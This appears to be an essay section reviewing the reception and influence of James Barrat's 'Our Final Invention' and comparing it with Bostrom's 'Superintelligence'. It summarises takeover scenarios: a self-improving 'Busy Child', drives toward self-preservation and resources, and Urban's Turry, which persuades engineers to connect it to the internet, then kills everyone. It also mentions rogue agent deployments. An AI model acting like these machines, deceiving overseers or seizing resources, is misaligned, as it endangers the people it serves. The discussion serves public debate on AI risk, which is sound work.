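Loosemore's paper does not name Barrat in its text or references. It argues against Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, and criticizes Marcus for repeating the dopamine story in an earlier New Yorker article. Loosemore's longer essay with the same title adds Hawking but still does not mention Barrat. His argument applies to the book because Barrat describes the same sort of nanny, a machine that locks someone in at home to keep them safe. Loosemore was not skeptical of everything in the book, since he and Goertzel had written a 2012 chapter called "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable".

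The standard reply is that a machine can understand an intention without adopting it. A tax lawyer may know what a legislature meant by a law and still use the loophole. Similarly, a machine could know that its programmers never wanted the drip and still pursue the goal they gave it. Loosemore insisted that his point concerned logic, not values. But the machine's plan is a mistake only by the standard of what the programmers meant. If its goal is whatever they wrote down, it can admit that it is fallible, check its work carefully, and find no error.

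Loosemore proposed "checking code" that would compare the machine's plans with its makers' intentions and have final authority over what the machine does. This seems sensible, but people would have to get the checking code right, which is the problem Barrat was describing. The Bayesian Investor blogger wanted to know how such a machine would handle its goal before it reached human level, which is when people would have to install the goal.

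In 2026, Loosemore looks partly right. He blamed the disaster stories on the assumption that AI would consist of explicit logical rules, and he preferred designs closer to neural networks, which developers went on to build. These systems usually understand ordinary requests, so the literal-minded genie was a poor picture of them. But the agents in METR's study of rogue deployments were also systems of this kind, so understanding what people want has not made them reliably obedient.

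Barrat also expected neural networks to play a big role in AGI. In the excerpt about Good, he writes that nobody understands what happens inside them, and that they can therefore "never be truly and verifiably" safe. "Never" is too strong, but nobody has yet verified that a frontier system is safe.

### What AI researchers expected

Barrat was writing against the majority view among AI researchers. Baum wrote in his review that most of them dismissed the idea of an AI takeover, and that even AGI researchers were divided. He based the claim about AGI researchers on interviews with 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in Washington in March 2009. According to *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), eleven of them were in academia, including six doctoral students, and most of the others worked at companies or independent research organizations. All but four were actively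 doing AI research.

The interviewers asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AGI to pass the Turing test, by conversing well enough to seem human, was built by an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Answers varied widely. Four of the 21 respondents put the chance above 60 percent in all three cases. So about a fifth of this small group were at least as worried as Barrat, though a bad outcome need not mean extinction. Some worried more about AGI itself, and others about the people who would control it.

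The AGI-11 poll supports the same conclusion, since only about 15 percent of respondents did not expect AGI to be a net positive. According to Mills, many of their comments suggested that the poll could have offered more or different answers. Barrat could fairly say that a minority of specialists shared his fears, but neither survey suggests that experts in general thought disaster likely.

*How long until human-level AI?*, the full write-up of the AGI-09 interviews, also reports strong disagreement about timing, though most of the specialists expected human-level AI within the coming decades. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median participant gave a 10 percent chance of AI passing the Turing test by 2020, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. AI Impacts cautions that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about dates. Academic AI researchers,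 a less committed group, were far more doubtful. Goertzel and colleagues cite a 2006 poll of them at another conference, in which 41 percent thought computers would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent answered "never". Given how well AI systems now converse, the AGI specialists' dates look too late, if anything, but they were closer to the truth than the wider field's more cautious estimates.

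### How the dates have fared

The jacket's "as little as a decade" ended in October 2023. By then AI could write essays and computer code but could not match people across a broad range of tasks, so the date was too early, though the jacket's word "could" makes the claim hard to refute. The publisher's catalogue description, which put catastrophe "within the next few years", was wrong. Barrat allowed more time in the book itself. In a passage that the Quicksilber blogger quotes, he expected early AGI "in the next decade or two", or between 2023 and 2033, so that forecast is still open.

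Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029. Marcus wrote in 2013 that he thought it would take at least twice as long, which means about 2045 or later. As of December 2026, Kurzweil's date looks more accurate. The strongest systems beat experts on some well-defined problems and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though they are less dependable on open-ended work. In 2025, Goertzel still expected AGI around 2029, but not from larger versions of today's language models. If he is right that something else is needed, Marcus's later date could still be correct.

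Marcus supported his estimate by listing what machines still lacked in 2013: common sense, vision, language and the ability to create other machines. AI systems now handle images and language well and help build their successors. People still argue about whether these systems have common sense.

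## Comparison with Bostrom's Superintelligence, and mentions in the debate of 2014 and 2015

In July 2014, nine months after *Our Final Invention* came out, Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. He made much the same argument and got far more attention for it. Bostrom also thought superintelligence would probably be catastrophic unless people took great care, so anyone who calls Barrat alarmist for that conclusion has to say the same of Bostrom. The two writers differ more in how they argue and how much doubt they admit than in what they conclude.

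### One argument in two kinds of book

Barrat wrote for a commercial publisher and a general reader. He reported on people and places, and his chapter on the intelligence explosion starts with the mountain scenery along Interstate 81. Bostrom was a professor of philosophy who ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Oxford University Press published his book. He laid out the possibilities at each stage and examined them in turn. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) describes how Bostrom considers simulated brains, genetic enhancement, brain implants and networks of people and machines before defending AI as the most plausible route to superintelligence.

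Both authors built on Omohundro and Yudkowsky, but the overlap doesn't mean that Bostrom borrowed from Barrat. Bostrom had published his main claims about machines' goals in 2012, and his book was well under way when Barrat's appeared. Wikipedia's article on *Superintelligence* cites a trade magazine's report that Oxford University Press had acquired the book by November 21, 2013, seven weeks after Barrat's was published.

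Berke classed both books as popular science but thought Bostrom's required more thought from the reader. In Berke's view, Bostrom supplied a vocabulary that let optimists and pessimists address the same questions, while Barrat concentrated on who would build AI and why. Berke also credited Barrat with arguing that even a low probability of extinction is more urgent than a likely but moderate harm, such as a self-driving car injuring a pedestrian. The Bayesian Investor blogger wanted Barrat to make this argument to doubters. Berke was less fair in describing Barrat's AI as "a killing machine, bent on global domination". Berke's alternative description, a machine that unwittingly destroys the planet's resources, is much closer to Barrat's main argument.

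Berke thought Barrat and Bostrom should have looked harder at earlier technologies, such as nuclear weapons and space travel, whose predicted catastrophes had not happened, partly because of cooperation, safeguards and technical limits. But nuclear weapons are a poor example to use for dismissing Barrat, since people avoided disaster partly by taking the warnings seriously.

Brundage counted Barrat's book among the "journalistic books" that preceded Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and considered Bostrom's clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than any of its predecessors. But Tom Chivers of *The Daily Telegraph* found it difficult, though rewarding, according to Wikipedia's article on the book. In an online discussion in early 2015, one reader recommended *Superintelligence* as the ideal book-length introduction to AI risk, while another preferred Barrat's book, finding it more accessible.

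Ronald Bailey reviewed both books for Reason. He had called Barrat's "terrific", and he thought Bostrom made a strong case that controlling AI was the "essential task of our age". Bailey found the argument persuasive in both books, so Barrat's looser treatment apparently did not make it less convincing to him.

The blogger at Fourmilab (2014), who also read both books, had been "oddly ambivalent" about Barrat's argument and was impatient with parts of Bostrom's. The blogger complained that philosophers tend to offer indirect, untestable arguments, and that the second half of *Superintelligence* was full of "fuzzy speculation" unlikely to lead to clear policies before superintelligent machines arrived.

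### Remedies and doubts

That complaint resembles Baum's that *Our Final Invention* was weak on solutions, although Bostrom gave remedies far more space than Barrat did. He considered, for example, an "oracle" that could only answer questions, and concluded that most sensible-sounding safeguards are surprisingly dangerous. Brundage admired this part of the book but thought that even the better ideas were far from usable. He also found few concrete proposals in the closing chapters on society. Bostrom recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but gave little guidance on which technologies to slow or speed up, or how.

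A reader who wanted to know what to do could therefore finish either book disappointed. Bostrom did more for researchers, because he explained in detail why the simple fixes fail, which gave them problems to work on.

Bostrom was also more careful about dates than Barrat's publisher. He gave human-level machines "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and allowed that they might come much sooner or much later. He thought the results could be extremely good or as bad as extinction. But he could be as frightening as Barrat. In a passage that Tim Urban quotes on his blog, Wait But Why, Bostrom compares humanity facing an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb".

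The most useful difference between the books concerns takeoff speed. Barrat illustrated a fast takeoff with the story of the Busy Child. Bostrom used a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard that system is to improve. At first, human developers supply most of the effort. After what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system supplies most of it, so each gain in intelligence also increases the effort available for the next gain.

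The outcome then depends on recalcitrance, assuming effort is proportional to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, as the Busy Child's does. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a constant rate. If recalcitrance rises faster than intelligence, growth slows, even though the system is working on itself.

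Bostrom took a fast or moderate takeoff seriously but wrote that a slow one "cannot be excluded". Because he had broken the problem into parts, critics could dispute them separately. Brundage describes three of the replies:

- Katja Grace, a researcher who studied AI forecasts, looked at whether more effort makes a technology improve faster, using funding as a stand-in for effort. She found surprisingly little evidence of a strong relationship.
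- The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many separate mental tasks. There is no one place to improve it, so he could not see how a single project would outrun the rest of the world.
- Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has since become one of the best-known people warning about AI, thought research might hit a wall of complexity. In that case, computers might become as smart as people, with quicker access to knowledge, but not superintelligent.

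These objections count against Barrat's two-day takeoff at least as much as against Bostrom's more cautious version. Bostrom didn't refute them, but he gave skeptics arguments they could respond to.

### Who named Barrat in 2014

Public concern about AI grew quickly in 2014, when Barrat's book was already on sale. Some of the people who raised the alarm mentioned the book, and others didn't. Neither fact alone is strong evidence of whether it influenced them, since people can recommend a book that only confirmed what they thought, or learn from one without mentioning it.

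The first prominent warning of the year came in April, in an op-ed that Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, organized with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. According to The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, an excerpt from a *Washington Post* article, the four complained that experts were not taking the threat of runaway AI seriously. CNBC's headline attributed to Hawking the claim that AI could end mankind. The op-ed does not mention Barrat. It starts from the film *Transcendence* and credits I. J. Good with the idea that machines could repeatedly improve their own design.

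On August 3, Elon Musk tweeted that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a separate tweet, he added that "while on the subject of AI risk", Barrat's book was "also worth reading". The endorsement of Barrat was brief, and the line about nuclear weapons got the headlines.

Reporters mostly discussed the two books in the same order as Musk. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*, from August, introduces Bostrom's book first and then spends two sentences on Barrat's. *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014), from CSER, the Cambridge center on existential risk, mentions only Bostrom, who was on the center's board, although its co-founder Huw Price had endorsed Barrat's book as "important and disturbing". Barrat's book was much easier for Americans to buy at the time, because Bostrom's was not due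 out in the United States until September 1, according to East Idaho News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014).

An August report, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014), made more use of Barrat. Pasick drew on him to explain the drives toward self-preservation and gathering resources, and quoted his warning that "without meticulous, countervailing instructions", a self-improving machine would go to ridiculous lengths to achieve its goals. Most of the rest of the argument relied on Bostrom, Yudkowsky and two of Bostrom's colleagues.

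Bostrom soon received more attention than Barrat. *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), a September post on the discussion site MetaFilter, links to reviews of Bostrom's book by Bailey, CNN, *The Economist*, the *Financial Times*, *The Guardian* and *The Telegraph*, but does not mention Barrat. In October Musk told an audience at MIT that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* covered the speech and mentioned his recommendations of both books, again with Bostrom's first.

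Barrat's most flattering mention came in December, after Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. TIME's *5 Very Smart People Who Think Artificial Intelligence Could Bring the Apocalypse* lists him fourth, after Hawking, Musk and Bostrom and ahead of Vernor Vinge. The entry calls his book "new", though it was 14 months old, and uses the same quotation about countervailing instructions that Pasick had used. But its paraphrase of Barrat's argument, that intelligent beings are "innately driven" to gather resources, turns Omohundro's argument about what would help a machine reach its goals into a claim about the machine's nature.

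The TIME entry shows that a journalist looking for people worried about AI could find Barrat and thought he belonged alongside famous people, but not that he had persuaded any of them. His publisher's speakers bureau nonetheless used the entry to promote him. Macmillan Speakers' *James Barrat* says TIME chose him because of his "groundbreaking nonfiction bestseller", but gives no sales figure.

### Barrat in Wait But Why

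Urban's two-part essay of January 2015 is the best evidence that Barrat's book shaped what other people read. Urban was a popular blogger, and readers had shared the first part about 22,000 times on social media by the time the second appeared on his blog, Wait But Why. There he recommends three books. He calls Bostrom's the most rigorous and thorough look at the dangers, and Barrat's "the best overall overview of the whole topic and fun to read". The third is Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*.

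Urban also used Barrat as a source. He borrowed Barrat's comparison with a government health agency issuing a serious warning about vampires to explain why people don't take AI seriously. He cited the AGI-11 poll for its forecasts of when AGI would arrive, calling it recent although it was more than three years old. For whether AGI would turn out well, he cited Bostrom and Müller's survey instead, in which respondents gave a good or extremely good outcome an average chance of 52 percent. Respondents to the AGI-11 poll had also answered that question, and were much more optimistic.

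Urban also calls superintelligence "ASI", as Barrat does, and tells a story much like the Busy Child's, about a machine named Turry built to write notes by hand. Turry becomes superintelligent, persuades the engineers to connect it to the internet for an hour, and kills everyone a month later so that it can go on practicing its handwriting. But Urban labels the stages of Turry's plan with Bostrom's terms, such as "covert preparation phase". He seems to have taken the theory largely from Bostrom, and may have learned from Barrat how to tell it as a story.

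Tegmark's new organization, the Future of Life Institute, later recommended Urban's essay. *Wait But Why* (Guan, 2015), a June 2015 post on the institute's website, called it "a perfect primer for the layperson". Readers who followed that advice would have seen Barrat's poll and, at the end, a recommendation of his book. Barrat probably influenced some people in this way even though they never opened his book.

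In January 2015 the institute published an open letter, with a research agenda attached, urging researchers to do more work on making AI "robust and beneficial". The letter doesn't mention Barrat or Bostrom, and its language is much milder than theirs.

By the end of 2015, journalists were covering the worry about AI as news in itself. A *Washington Post* article on people disillusioned with technology, which NDTV reprinted as *Techno-Sceptics' Objection Growing Louder*, puts *Our Final Invention* on an imaginary college syllabus, "to scare the students silly". When the article turns to AI, it credits Bostrom with the ideas and describes Tegmark as the person driving the conversation, but does not mention Barrat again. The excerpt in *The Week* includes much of the same material on AI but leaves out the syllabus, so it does not mention Barrat at all.

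### How "also worth reading" became "one of five books"

The American publisher's description of Barrat's book now begins with the claim that Musk named it "one of five books everyone should read about the future". The most likely source is Money's *5 Books About the Future That Tech Billionaire Elon Musk Swears By*. Money's staff, not Musk, compiled that list from remarks he had made on different occasions, and his remark about Barrat's book was that it was "worth reading".

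Money's list also includes books that aren't about the future, such as one on why structures stay up, which Musk had praised as an introduction to structural design, and Peter Thiel's advice on startups. The article is undated, but it includes Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, which Musk also called "worth reading" in a tweet of August 29, 2017, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk warns AI will be 'best or worst thing for humanity'*. So the list probably came at least three years after Musk's tweet about Barrat.

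Articles of this sort often use the words "everyone should read." Business Insider's *11 books Elon Musk thinks everyone should read* is the site's own selection, drawn from "Musk's past interviews and social media history." Barrat's publisher seems to have treated a journalist's list as Musk's own. The audiobook description of *Our Final Invention* opens with the Huffington Post's praise and doesn't mention Musk, so the claim about him may have been added later. Musk did recommend the book, and the publisher could have quoted him accurately.

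Later writers who quoted Musk often used only one tweet. Shermer's *Apocalypse A.I* opens with Musk on Bostrom, followed by Hawking and Bill Gates, and then uses Yudkowsky and Bostrom to explain how a disaster might happen. Barrat does not appear in this sequence. Scholars who did cite him sometimes used little more than his title. Makridakis's *The forthcoming Artificial Intelligence (AI) revolution* cites the book for the idea that intelligent machines may become our "final invention".

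### Other routes to the same fear

The best-known people in this debate did not need Barrat to introduce them to the idea. Bostrom had been publishing on it for years. Tegmark met Bostrom at a conference in California in 2005, and recalls in a passage quoted by NDTV that they talked about doomsday scenarios over wine. Hawking could have heard the argument from Tegmark or Russell, his co-authors on the op-ed. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, had endorsed Barrat's book, but he had helped launch the Cambridge center before the book came out.

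Musk's concern about AI is harder to trace to either book. In June 2014, before *Superintelligence* was published, he told CNBC that he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on the technology, and he mentioned *The Terminator*. So Bostrom's book probably did not start his concern. Barrat's had been out for eight months and could have, but nobody has shown that Musk had read it by then, and he could also have heard about the danger through his investments.

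Research funding also went mainly to people who already had institutions. Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety, with $1.5 million of it intended for a center led by Bostrom, according to Brundage. Barrat had no research center to fund and no technical program for others to pursue. Miller, a columnist, had called for a presidential commission, but none of the scientists' later appeals depended on his proposal.

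The book's influence is easier to see among people who were new to the subject. Miller was one of them, and Urban wrote that he had not been thinking much about AI either before he began his research. Barrat was only one of several sources for Urban's essay, but Urban, who had also read Bostrom, told newcomers that Barrat's book was the best overview.
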